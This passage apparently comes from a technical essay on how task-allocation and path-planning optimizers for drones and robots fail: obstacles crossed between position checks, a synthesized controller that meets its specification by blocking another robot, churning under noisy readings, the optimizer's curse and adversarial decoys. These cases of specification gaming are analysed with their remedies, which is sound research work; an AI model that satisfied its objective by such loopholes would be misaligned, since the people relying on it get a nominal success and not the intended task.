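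In another set of simulations, which assigns weapons to targets, the effect of using the wrong model depends on the danger to the weapons and how quickly targets lose value. Each weapon has some probability of surviving one unit of distance over a missile site, and targets lose value with every stage of the attack. With a survival probability of 0.80 and a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that strikes in stages is worth 17.8 points, compared with 2.8 for one that treats the risk as fixed and strikes everything at once. With a survival probability of 0.98 and a discount factor of 0.6, the plans are worth 82.4 and 81.2 points, so the wrong model makes little difference when the danger is low and targets lose value quickly.

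The better model also takes longer to solve. For ten weapons and ten targets, the exact staged plan is worth 160 points and took 56.2 seconds to find, while the fixed-risk plan is worth 21.9 and took 0.1 seconds. The exact method's computing time grows exponentially with the number of targets. An approximation that looks two stages ahead found a plan worth 160 in 13.4 seconds. An engineer may therefore knowingly keep a wrong planning model because the accurate one is too slow for replanning in flight.

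### Crossing an obstacle between two checks

The fixed-risk model underrates a good plan, but other gaps in the planner's model make an impossible plan look good. A solver that searches thoroughly is likely to find such a plan.

In *Aircraft Trajectory Planning With Collision Avoidance Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2002), Richards and How plan flight paths with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method for problems with linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. At each time step, yes-or-no variables (1 or 0) record which side of an obstacle the aircraft is on. The program forbids positions inside the obstacle, but it checks only at the time steps. In one example, the vehicle's top speed was 0.225 metres per second and the program checked every two seconds, so the vehicle could travel 0.45 metres between checks. Its best path cut the corners of the obstacles.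 To prevent this, Richards and How make the obstacles slightly larger in the program than in reality.

With longer steps, a vehicle can pass all the way through an obstacle. Suppose it can fly 200 m between checks, and a wall 150 m thick and 1 km wide lies between it and its destination. The near face is 100 m ahead, and the destination is 400 m ahead, behind the middle of the wall. At full speed, the vehicle would be inside the wall at the first check, so the program rejects that plan. But the vehicle can fly 75 m in the first step, 200 m in the second and 125 m in the third. It is then at 75 m, 275 m and 400 m when checked, always outside the wall. Going around takes about 1,180 m, or six steps. The shortest plan that passes the checks therefore goes straight through the wall, and its first step is slow only so that the first two checks fall on either side.

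Enlarging the obstacle prevents this at a price. For a wall this thick, the remaining danger is a diagonal cut across a corner. If the vehicle covers a distance $D$ between checks, the deepest such cut reaches

$$\frac{D}{2\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.35D$$

inside each edge, so the margin must be at least that wide. For $D = 200$ m, it is 71 m. Two obstacles 140 m apart then merge into one, and the solver can no longer find a perfectly safe route between them. Checking twice as often halves the margin, but makes the problem larger and slower to solve.

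Richards and Turnbull (2013) proposed a neater repair in *Inter-sample avoidance in trajectory optimizers using mixed-integer linear programming*. If the vehicle is on one side of the obstacle at one check, such as the left, it must also be on that side at the next check. A straight line between two points to the left of an obstacle stays to the left of it, so the vehicle cannot hit the obstacle on the way. The jump from 75 m to 275 m breaks this rule because no side of the wall contains both points. The method assumes that the vehicle flies straight between checks, and the paper adds an extension for curved paths.

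Their rule also forbids some safe paths. For example, a vehicle rounding the lower-right corner of an obstacle must be both below the obstacle and to the right of it at the moment of a check, which can add a time step. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira (2025), in *Improved Corner Cutting Constraints for Mixed-Integer Motion Planning*, require only that the vehicle pass through that region at some point between two checks. In 400 randomly generated scenes, this lowered a combined measure of time and control effort from an average of 5.32 to 4.44. It also raised the average solving time from 2.6 to 18.9 seconds, and the slowest case took more than four and a half minutes. Caregnato-Neto and Ferreira consider only the older rule fast enough for a vehicle that keeps replanning as it moves.

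Some recent work still has this gap. Dirckx, Swevers and Decré (2026) describe the same choice between coarse time grids, which need little computation but allow violations between checks, and fine grids, which need much more. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) proves safety guarantees for a controller that steers robots among hidden moving obstacles. The proofs assume continuous checking, but the implementation checks at sampled times, so it does not rule out violations in between. A plotted path in *Augmented Lagrangian Methods as Layered Control Architectures* (2023) appears to take a car-like robot through an obstacle. The paper calls the path "indeed feasible as all the black dots lie outside the blue box". The dots are the sampled positions, so the path does meet the program's definition of feasible.

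Richards and How found another gap, in their model of turning. An aircraft of mass $m$ flying at speed $v$ under a sideways force $f$ turns at a rate of

$$\omega = \frac{f}{mv}$$

Richards and How chose the maximum force so that this formula gives the real aircraft's turning limit, 15 degrees per second, at top speed. At half speed, the same force allows twice that turning rate in the model, but the real aircraft cannot turn that fast. This does no harm in open space, because the objective is to arrive early and slowing down wastes time. Among obstacles, however, a slow, sharp turn can make a shorter route possible. The planned path slightly exceeded the limit in some of its tightest turns. When they cut the maximum force by 20%, the solver chose a different route that the aircraft could fly. They advise checking every planned path against the real aircraft's limits and planning again if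 it exceeds them.

### A robot that satisfies its specification by blocking another

Planning models also contain assumptions about other agents, and a controller may be able to make those assumptions false. This happens in reactive synthesis, a method for automatically generating a controller from a logical specification. The specification usually has the form $A \Rightarrow G$, where $A$ is an assumption about the environment and $G$ is what the controller must achieve. This formula is true whenever $A$ is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making $A$ false, without achieving $G$.

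*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze. GR(1) is a class of specifications that software can solve relatively quickly. The maze has two rows of three cells, and the robots can move between rows only in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep returning to the upper-left and lower-right corners forever. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps returning to the lower-left and upper-right corners. Both need the middle column, so the sensible strategy is to take turns. The controlled robot waits for the other to pass, crosses to its other corner, and later waits again before crossing back.

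The synthesis tool slugs instead returned a strategy that blocks the other robot. If the other robot moves to the upper row, the controlled robot drives into the lower-left corner and stays there forever. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the controlled robot parks in the middle passage. Either way, the other robot can no longer keep visiting its corners, so $A$ is false, $A \Rightarrow G$ is true, and the controlled robot never has to visit its own corners again. Majumdar and colleagues report that synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies.

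They fix the problem by accepting a strategy as a solution only if, at every point in a run, the other robot still has some way to meet its goals. With this requirement, their algorithm produces the turn-taking strategy. Adding another goal of the usual kind to the specification would not work, because a goal describes what happens during a run, whereas the new requirement concerns what the other robot could still do. The new algorithm's computing time grows with problem size at the same rate as the standard algorithm's.

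Both the maze and the air raid involve the false assumption that a vehicle's actions leave the rest of the world unchanged. In the air raid, this assumption is built into the fixed-risk model, so the solver cannot plan a strike to protect another drone. In the maze, only the designer makes the assumption. The model correctly represents that one robot can block the other, so the solver can use blocking in its plans.

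### Which of these deserve to be called gaming?

The drones at base gain nothing from the fault in their model. Staying there earns exactly what the allocator predicts, but the allocator undervalues the better plan. A wrong model can lead to gaming, as it did with the simulated robot that slid along the ground, but in that case the fault made the unwanted behaviour possible and caused it to be rewarded.

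The risk-ignoring plan is closer to gaming because the model greatly overestimates its value. The plan would earn 290 points before any deduction for time if every drone survived, but it is worth only 81.4 at seven times the normal threat. Still, the planner would return the same plan if there were no air defences, so "ignorance" seems a better word than "gaming".

By the same test, flying through the wall is gaming. Without the wall, the best plan takes two full-speed steps. With the wall, the plan slows down first so that it can cross the wall between two checks. It scores better than every route that avoids the wall, but it destroys the vehicle. Rounding error from a coarse time grid is a fair explanation for a corner clipped within a safety margin, but a less convincing one for a 150 m wall. The slow, sharp turn is a milder case, since the solver gives up speed to get a turning rate that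 only the model allows.

The blocking robot is also gaming its specification, even though taking turns would satisfy it equally well. The specification has no score and is either satisfied or not. The maze therefore resembles the needless detour, where a good plan and a wasteful one tied. But the waste in the detour did not help earn the score, while the robot satisfies its specification by blocking.

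A small change to the maze removes the tie. If a wall sealed off the upper-left corner, the controlled robot could never do its job, and it could satisfy the specification only by blocking the other robot. The tool would still report success and return a controller, even though the task is impossible.

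## Failures caused by noisy target values

Noisy information about targets can make an allocator send its vehicles back and forth, even when it has a sensible objective, an accurate planning model and an exact solver. If the allocator recomputes the best plan after every sensor reading, small errors reorder targets of similar value and the vehicles keep changing course, which engineers call churning.

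Alighanbari compares such an allocator to a controller that reacts so quickly that it tracks sensor errors as well as real changes. In one example from the thesis, a vehicle flies towards whichever of two targets has the higher reading. It heads for one, turns towards the other at the next step, turns back, and is still alternating late in the mission. Alighanbari calls this an extreme case but expects churning to be harder to spot in a large fleet, where every vehicle has its own noisy sensors. Another researcher, Tierno, had seen modelling errors in the cost calculations cause similar switching.

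### Four equal targets

Alighanbari's main test has four targets, each with a true value of 5. At each of 30 steps, the allocator gets a new reading for every target, with an error between -0.5 and 0.5, and picks the two targets with the highest readings. It picks targets 1 and 2 at the first step and targets 1 and 4 at the second, and its choice keeps changing after that. The thesis reports 30 different plans, but there can be at most six, because four targets allow only six pairs. If the errors are independent, each pair is equally likely at every step, so the plan changes five times out of six on average.

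Every pair has a true value of 10 points, so the allocator loses no target value by picking the wrong one. The harm comes from switching, which this objective doesn't account for. The test doesn't measure that harm either, because its targets have no locations.

In an invented example, a drone starts halfway between two equally valuable targets, each ten steps away in opposite directions. At every step it moves towards the target with the higher reading. Each direction is equally likely, so the drone follows a random walk and needs $10^2 = 100$ steps on average to reach either target. A drone that picked one target at random and kept going would need ten. With fuel for 30 steps, the first drone runs out before reaching a target about six times in seven.

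An objective that discounts late visits can prevent some of this, because flying towards one target raises its discounted value relative to the other's. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same noise, a drone that is one step past the midpoint never turns back. It is then 9 steps from one target and 11 from the other. Even the worst pair of readings gives $4.5 \times 0.9^9 = 1.74$ points for the nearer target and $5.5 \times 0.9^{11} = 1.73$ for the farther one. With a discount factor of 0.99, noise can still turn the drone around one step before it arrives. Discounting also helps less when both targets lie in roughly the same direction, since the drone approaches both at once.

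### Penalizing recent flips

A hard limit on how much the plan may change at each step is an obvious remedy, but it can leave the solver with no admissible plan. Alighanbari also tried keeping each target in or out of the plan for at least three or five steps. The plan changed less often but still followed the noise, because a choice based on a bad reading could last for several steps.

The filtered objective instead subtracts a penalty for changing the plan, and the penalty is larger for targets that have recently gone in and out of it. At each step, the allocator first computes the plan it would choose without any penalty. In that unfiltered plan, $x_k(i)$ is 1 if target $i$ is included at step $k$ and 0 if it isn't. The fleet follows a second plan, $y_k$, which maximizes

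$$\sum_i c_k(i)\,y_k(i) - \sum_i \beta_k(i)\,\bigl|y_k(i)-y_{k-1}(i)\bigr|$$

Here $c_k(i)$ is the latest reading for target $i$. The absolute difference is 1 if the fleet's plan adds or drops the target and 0 otherwise. The size of the penalty depends on how often the unfiltered plan has flipped:

$$\beta_k(i) = \sum_{j=1}^{q} b_j\,\bigl|x_{k-j}(i)-x_{k-j-1}(i)\bigr|$$

The designer chooses how many past flips to count, $q$, and the weights $b_j$, which are smaller for older flips. Adding or dropping a target therefore carries a large penalty if noise keeps moving it in and out of the unfiltered plan. If neither target in a swap has flipped recently, the swap carries no penalty, so after a quiet spell the fleet can react at once to a real change or to a single bad reading.

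In the four-target test, the filtered plan followed the noise much less than the unfiltered one. Alighanbari then raised the value of target 2 by 0.7 at step 7 and lowered it by 1.4 at step 16, and the filtered plan adjusted each time. Both changes were fairly easy to detect because each was larger than the biggest possible error in a single reading and lasted many steps.

In a larger simulation with 40 targets, 20 vehicles and 100 steps, Alighanbari measured how many targets each plan shared with the one before it. The filtered plans overlapped far more, but this only confirms that the filter reduces changes. An allocator that never updated its first plan would score perfectly on this measure, however bad the plan was. The comparison doesn't include the target value the fleet collected or the distance it flew, so it can't show whether the steadier plans were better.

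### When the change is real

The filter can delay a good decision. Suppose $b_1 = 0.4$, $b_2 = 0.2$ and $b_3 = 0.1$, and one drone must choose between targets A and B, which have been equally valuable so far. The drone is flying towards A. Noise has flipped the unfiltered plan at each of the last three steps, most recently back to A. B then permanently becomes worth 1 point more than A, and the noise stops.

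The penalty is 0.7 for dropping A and 0.7 for adding B. Switching would gain 1 point but incur a total penalty of 1.4, so the drone continues towards A. The unfiltered plan has now moved to B, which counts as another flip, and the total penalty at the next step is still 1.4. One step later, the older flips count for less, the total penalty is down to 0.6, and the drone turns around. If A and B are in opposite directions, the drone reaches B four steps later than it could have, because it spends two steps flying the wrong way and two flying back.

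The delay may be worth accepting to end the churning, but that depends on the mission. If B is a missile launcher that stays in the open for only a few steps, the delay can mean missing the target entirely. The filter also cannot separate noise from real values that change just as quickly. Alighanbari accepts this limitation and treats changes too rapid to track as noise.

A fixed penalty for every change would be simpler, but it could permanently block a small but real improvement. With a fixed penalty of 1.4 per swap, the drone in the example would never turn towards B. Alighanbari's doctoral thesis, *Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs* (2007), presents adjusting penalties to recent plan changes as the method's distinctive feature.

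### A bonus for keeping the same target

*Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments* (Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues, 2009) adapted the idea to a fleet without a central allocator. Each drone bids on tasks, and the drones exchange messages until no two claim the same one. To reduce churning, a drone adds a bonus to the score of any target in its previous plan. Like Alighanbari's penalties, the bonus depends on recent changes to the plan.

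One test of this used two drones, three targets and noisy target scores. Without the bonus, one drone switched among all three targets before settling on target 2, although target 1 was its best choice. With the bonus, it settled on target 1. In a second example with the bonus, the assignment stopped changing by the fourth step, and the final division of targets was optimal.

These runs show that churning can end in a worse assignment as well as a longer flight, which the four-target test could not show. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because Bertuccelli and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and chose a small example to keep the pictures easy to follow. A bonus could also hold a drone to a bad first choice, and a couple of successful runs can't rule that out.

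### Why the chosen targets look too good

Noise also makes the chosen plan look more valuable than it is. In the four-target test, the readings lie between 4.5 and 5.5, and four random points divide that interval into five equal parts on average. The sorted readings therefore average 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3. The allocator takes the top two, so its plan appears to be worth 10.4 points on average, but it is worth 10.

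The sensors in this test are unbiased, but picking the highest readings introduces error because those readings are more likely to be high by luck. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is closely related to regressional Goodhart, one of the four categories of Goodhart's law, and to the over-optimization of learned reward models.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its estimate. The decision-maker chooses option $i^*$, which has the highest estimate, while option $i'$ has the highest true value. Then

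$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

The first step holds because $i'$ is truly at least as good as $i^*$, and the second because $i^*$ has at least as high an estimate as $i'$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side is zero on average, so the left-hand side, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, is zero or more on average.

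The overestimate grows with the number of options. In Smith and Winkler's examples, which Ben-Haim reproduces, all options have the same true value and the errors follow a bell curve. The best-looking of three options is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, the best of four by 1.03 and the best of ten by 1.54. Alighanbari's noise has a different shape but gives almost the same result for four targets. The top target is overestimated by 0.3, which is 1.04 standard deviations. Errors that the options share matter less. A fault that raised all four readings by the same amount would not change which targets the allocator chose.

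A large overestimate doesn't mean that the choice was bad. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with equally spaced true values. Their original figures for the overestimate were wrong because of an error in the simulation, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, the earlier paper, published new ones. In this selection from them, the gap and the overestimate are in standard deviations of the noise:

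| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The overestimate is largest when the gap is zero, but all three options are then equally good, so the choice between them doesn't matter. With a gap of 1, the decision-maker picks an inferior option 27% of the time and loses at least one standard deviation each time.

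Even with equal targets, the overestimate can cause a bad decision if the allocator knows the exact value of the alternative. Suppose leaving the drones at base earns a guaranteed 10.2 points. That is better than any mission in the four-target test, but the best pair of readings exceeds 10.2 most of the time. When it does, the allocator launches a mission that earns 0.2 points less than staying at base.

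Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation of the option's value and so pulls extreme estimates towards what is typical. If the prior expectation is 5 and each reading gets half the weight, the top two readings shrink from 5.3 and 5.1 to 5.15 and 5.05, and the plan appears to be worth 10.2. Ben-Haim objects that someone has to supply the probability distributions. A fleet could estimate them from records of past missions, but it would have to guess for a new kind of target.

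In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd and colleagues (2026) applied a similar correction to online experiments at Meta, where the product version that tests best tends to look better than it is. They report that their estimates are less biased than those from existing methods, even when the data substantially violate the model's assumptions.

This kind of correction doesn't stop churning. When all the readings are equally noisy and share a prior expectation, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged, so the allocator picks the same targets it would pick without the correction. Averaging several successive readings of each target would help, because independent errors partly cancel out. But an average takes time to reflect a real change, so it causes the same kind of delay as the filter.

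### Planning for bad readings

Robust assignment means choosing plans that remain good even if the information about targets is wrong. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Robust planning for heterogeneous UAVs in uncertain environments*, developed methods that hedge against the worst case. A crude version subtracts the largest possible error from each reading and picks the targets with the highest remaining values.

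Subtracting each reading's maximum error before comparing targets helps when some readings are much noisier than others. Suppose target A is worth 5 but its readings can be off by 2, while target B is worth 4.8 and its readings are off by at most 0.1. An allocator that compares the raw readings switches targets at about half of all steps. With the subtraction, it chooses A only when A's reading is about 1.9 points above B's, so it mostly stays with B and switches at about one step in seven. This loses roughly 0.1 points of true value per step compared with using the raw readings. In the four-target test, however, the allocator would subtract 0.5 from every reading, which would leave the ranking unchanged, so the plan would change exactly as often as before.

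In *A Robust Approach to the UAV Task Assignment Problem*, Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How (2006) note that robust plans can be too conservative over long missions, while frequent replanning uses the latest information but can cause churning. They combine the two by choosing robust plans and filtering the changes between them, which improved worst-case results and limited churning in their simulations. Alighanbari's doctoral thesis also reports that the combination performed better than either method alone.

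In Bertuccelli's thesis, the allocator can also send one drone to inspect a target before another strikes. Suppose one target is certainly worth 5 points and a second is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8. Without more information, striking either earns 5 on average. If a reconnaissance drone first finds out the second target's value, the fleet can strike that target when it is worth 8 and the other when it isn't, for an average of 6.5. The reconnaissance flight earns nothing directly, but it raises the average by 1.5 points, not counting the resources it uses. As with the escort that clears a route for another drone, the allocator will assign the flight only if its planning model includes the benefit to the drone that follows.

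## How well Goodhart's four categories fit allocation failures

An allocator that picks targets by their noisy readings overestimates the ones it picks, a recognized form of Goodhart's law. Most of the other failures are harder to classify. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. A bad plan meets this definition only if the score was initially related to the goal and the search for a high score broke that relationship.

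"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" describes a regulator, meaning anyone who makes decisions using a proxy. Every possible state of the world $s$ has a true value $G(s)$ and a measured value $M(s)$, and the regulator can use only $M(s)$. It accepts only states where $M(s) \ge c$, and a higher threshold $c$ means stronger optimization. An allocator with an exact solver is an extreme case, because it accepts only a plan with the best possible score.

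### The four categories

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy:

$$M = G + \text{normal}(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

The noise in the proxy $M$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A state with a high $M$ probably has a high goal value $G$, but its noise is probably above average too. Suppose target values are normally distributed with variance 1 and the sensor adds unbiased normal noise with variance 0.25. Targets that read 2 points above average then have true values that average only 1.6 points above it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact proxy.

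In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the world into unusual states where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did in ordinary ones. One cause is a simplified proxy that is accurate only in familiar conditions. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as $M = G(s) + G'(s)$, where $G'(s)$ can be read as an error that depends on the state. The other cause is a change in the relationship itself once the proxy passes some value $a$:

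$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

A wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit would produce such a change.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own action changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal, which can happen even if the regulator understood the original relationship correctly. For example, someone who uses a model of wind speed to place windmills may build so many that the windmills change the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant use diagrams instead of formulas for this category. The regulator may act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on a link in the chain between them, or directly on the proxy, like a teacher who changes students' grades.

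In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals causes the failure, often through one of the other mechanisms, for example by adding to the noise.

### Noisy readings and impossible flight paths

Overestimated targets fit the regressional category closely because each reading is a true value plus noise. Alighanbari's four-target test is a slightly odd example because all the targets were equally valuable, so there was no correlation between reading and value to weaken. The fit is complete when the targets differ in value.

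Churning fits only partly. Noise reorders the targets, but the harm comes from turning around in flight, which the objective doesn't count.

Richards and How's aircraft planner is a clear example of extremal Goodhart. Its model of turning is accurate at top speed but allows turns that are too sharp at lower speeds. When there were obstacles, the search for a fast route led the planner to choose those lower speeds, where the model is inaccurate.

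The flight through a wall between two position checks is similar. If a vehicle crossed the 150 m wall in 200 m steps with random timing, it would be inside the wall at one of the checks three times in four. The checks are therefore a fair test of an unoptimized plan, but the solver adjusts the timing until no check occurs while the vehicle is inside the wall.

### When the danger grows

Whether a rise in enemy threat can produce a Goodhart effect is less clear. In the simulated air raid, the planner that ignores risk returns the same plan at every threat level. It always predicts about 290 points, with 140 for the targets and 150 for safe returns, before a small deduction for time. Optimization therefore did not move the plan into a new region, and the model became less accurate because the enemy changed.

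Comparing several plans complicates this. At seven times the normal threat, the falling-risk planner chose the middle plan below, which visits the central target and two air defences.

| Plan | Score if risk is ignored | True value at 7 times the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at base | 150 | 150 |
| Visit three waypoints, defences first | about 270 | 208.7 |
| Visit all five waypoints at once | about 290 | 81.4 |

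At the normal threat level, the full raid has a higher score and true value than staying at base. At seven times that level, the true value across the three plans rises and then falls steeply as the score increases. The extremal category partly fits, because the enemy made the score unreliable for ambitious plans and the solver then chose the most ambitious one. Three plans are weak evidence, though, and the middle plan also differs in timing, because its central drone waits until the defences are gone. Losing that wait would cause some of the fall even without the two extra waypoints.

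### Good plans that the planner undervalues

The planner that treats risk as fixed resembles a case of causal Goodhart, but it can still predict a plan's value correctly. Alighanbari and How, in *Cooperative Task Assignment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Adversarial Environments*, stress that each vehicle's actions can reduce the risk to the others. The planner ignores this effect, just as the windmill builder ignores the windmills' effect on the wind. Yet at seven times the normal threat, it keeps the fleet at base and predicts 150 points, which is exactly what the plan is worth.

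A simple identity shows why this matters. Let $c$ be the plan that the allocator chooses and $b$ the plan that is truly best. The loss from choosing $c$ is

$$G(b) - G(c) = \underbrace{G(b) - M(b)}_{\text{best plan undervalued}} + \underbrace{M(b) - M(c)}_{\text{never positive}} + \underbrace{M(c) - G(c)}_{\text{chosen plan overvalued}}$$

The middle term can't be positive, because the chosen plan has the highest score. Any loss must come from undervaluing the best plan, overvaluing the chosen one, or both. The risk-ignoring planner overvalues its choice by about 209 points. The fixed-risk planner doesn't overvalue its choice, but it loses 58.7 points because its model gives at most 150 points to a mission worth 208.7.

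Goodhart's law predicts that a score becomes less trustworthy the harder someone optimizes for it, so the law is about choices that the score overvalues. The causal category correctly describes the fixed-risk planner's mistake but predicts the wrong symptom.

Other failures have both the causal mistake and the symptom. In fleets that assign tasks by auction, each robot bids the amount by which it would improve the current plan. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards* (2025), an allocator that accepts several bids at once can overestimate their combined gain, because the tasks affect one another. For example, suppose two drones offer to photograph overlapping areas, and each flight is worth 10 points alone but the two are worth 14 together. An allocator that accepts both bids predicts 20 points and gets 14, because assigning the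 first flight reduces the value of the second. The paper's method accepts only the largest bid and then recalculates the others, so the second drone's next bid would be 4.

The idle vehicle that waits to collect a growing bonus also fits. Normally, a long wait is a sign that a task has been neglected. When the vehicle itself causes the wait, it earns more points without making the service more useful, like the teacher who changes the grades.

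The case of the robot that blocks another robot in a maze fits nearly as well. When one robot blocks the other, satisfying the specification no longer means doing the job, although there is no score to inflate.

### Is a missing term a Goodhart effect?

Starvation and needless detours fit the categories badly. In the starvation example, the vehicle earns exactly the 180 points that the objective assigns to its plan, with no noise or estimation involved. In the detour example, the wasteful plan and the direct plan have the same score, so optimization doesn't favour the wasteful one.

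A defender of the categories could reply that an incomplete objective is itself a proxy. The score counts points for tasks, while the commander also wants short waits, so the score and the commander's goal are different but related quantities. Manheim and Garrabrant allow for this by discussing goals with several causes, only some of which are related to the metric. They argue that selecting on such a metric can worsen regressional effects or create extremal ones.

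The reply works well for objectives with the wrong weights. In the earlier example of the vehicle with ten steps, the score is a good guide to the commander's value until the optimization becomes extreme. The objective gives 20 points for each high-priority task and 10 for each low-priority one, but the commander sees diminishing returns in both. Replacing ten low-priority tasks with eight high-priority and two low-priority ones raises the score from 100 to 180 and the commander's value from 31.6 to 70.7. Replacing the last two low-priority tasks raises the score to 200 but lowers the commander's value to 63.2.

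Starvation is different because, among plans that keep the vehicle busy, a higher score always means a longer wait for the low task. Serving it at the first step scores 171 points, serving it at the tenth scores 176.5, and never serving it scores 180. The score and prompt service were therefore in conflict from the start. Adding plans that leave the vehicle idle for long periods could create a positive relationship between score and prompt service, since these plans have low scores and long waits, but the result would then depend on how many such plans someone includes. Describing the fault as a missing term avoids that ambiguity and identifies what the engineer needs to repair.

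### When someone else games the allocator

In all these cases, the allocator finds a weakness in its own specification or model, whereas in the adversarial category an outsider exploits the allocator. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists several ways to do this. An opponent can feed the victim false evidence, hide true evidence, or exploit quirks in the victim's objective so that it pursues a different goal.

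Russia has flown cheap, unarmed decoy drones alongside armed ones to mislead Ukrainian air defences. Bellamy (2024) reported that Russia called the plan Operation False Target and intended it to make Ukraine use up scarce munitions. In early 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman said half of the drones were decoys (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). The Gerbera decoy carries radar reflectors to make it resemble the armed Shahed drone, according to CEPA, a policy institute.

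Some decoys look more important than the real weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses* (2025), drawing on the Ukrainian outlet Texty, describes wooden drones that look like large transport planes on radar. Defenders sometimes fire 30 to 40 shells at a single drone without hitting it. At about $9,000 per shell, that costs $270,000 to $360,000.

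These reports show an enemy manipulating the apparent value of targets, but they don't show that software chose which targets to engage. Ukraine's own decoys come closer to the allocator's situation because they are partly meant to make Russia waste single-use interceptor drones, as a source told Euromaidan Press in *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*. Tactics also keep changing. Russia increasingly used jet-powered drones from June 2026, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026*.

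Decoys can harm an allocation more than ordinary noise does. Suppose two interceptors face two real drones, each with a reading of 10, and two decoys that imitate larger aircraft and read 20. Choosing targets at random would stop one real drone on average, but choosing the highest readings would stop none, because the enemy has put the largest errors on the decoys.

A more capable planner would make the same mistake. *Decoy Allocation Games on Graphs with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) models an attacker that plans rationally but doesn't know that some locations are decoys. The defender has a limited number of decoys and places them to maximize the number of positions from which it can guarantee security. *Optimal Decoy Resource Allocation for Proactive Defense in Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (2023) tests a related method on simulated grids. In the larger grid, allocating resources to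 two decoys reduced the attacker's chance of reaching the real targets by 94%, to 5.1%.

An enemy who knows the objective could also cause starvation deliberately. To protect a missile launcher worth 10 points, the enemy would only have to present, at every step, a new decoy that looks worth 20.

*Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) describes CBAA, an auction algorithm in which each robot bids for targets according to distance and shares its bids with the others. When a robot receives a higher bid for a target than the one it has stored, it stores the higher bid instead. A robot that overstated its bids would win targets that others could reach more easily. If one organization owns the whole fleet, every robot calculates its bids honestly by the same formula, so the danger comes from a faulty or hijacked robot. If the robots have different owners,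 each owner has a reason to overstate its robots' bids.

Payments can remove a robot's reason to bid falsely. In *Multi-Agent Task Allocation in Complementary Teams* (2019), robots that find tasks auction them to robots that complete them, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Under this rule, an honest bid is never worse than a false one. Suppose a task is worth 10 to a bidder. If its rival bids 8, an honest bid of 10 wins and earns a profit of 2, and a bid of 15 would earn no more. If the rival bids 12, a bid of 15 wins but loses 2. *A Tractable Truthful Profit Maximization Mechanism Design with Autonomous Agents* (Montazeri, Kebriaei and Araabi, 2023) extends truthful reporting to agents who also decide how much to participate.

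Such payments don't prevent a bidder from lying about its identity. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) addresses this problem. Suppose a commander wants to hire drones for a delivery with two legs. One company can fly each leg at a cost of 5, and a rival offers the whole trip for 16. To encourage honesty, the auction pays each winner the highest price at which it would still have won. If the company bids 10 for the whole trip under its own name, it gets 16. If it poses as two companies that each bid 5 for one leg, each could have bid 11 and still won, so the company gets 22 in total.

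**Inflated priorities.** People who request deliveries or flights can game the allocator too. There seem to be no documented field cases in drone fleets, so the argument rests on Manheim and Garrabrant's models. In one, the regulator's metric $M_R$ combines its goal $G_R$ with an unrelated component $X$. The other agent then selects on a metric of its own:

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X$$

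Here $G_A$ is what the agent wants. Suppose a clerk lists four deliveries that are equally valuable to the commander, but the clerk wants only two of them to happen. Each urgency estimate could reasonably be a point higher or lower. If the clerk uses the high estimate for the two favoured deliveries and the low estimate for the others, every number is defensible, but the allocator always serves the clerk's favourites first.

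Incentives can make the problem worse. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed them. In their formula, an incentive adds the regulator's metric to whatever the agent already wanted:

$$G_{A_R} = G_{A_0} + M_R$$

If a fleet gives priority to clinics with little medicine left, a clinic has a reason to let its stock run down or, more easily, to exaggerate the shortage. Suppose there are ten requests, two of them truly urgent, and the fleet can serve two in time. If the labels are honest, it serves both urgent requests. If every clinic labels its request "urgent", choosing two at random serves an average of 0.4 truly urgent requests. The label was informative until the allocator began to reward it, which exactly matches the definition of a Goodhart effect.

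### When optimization stops helping and when it harms

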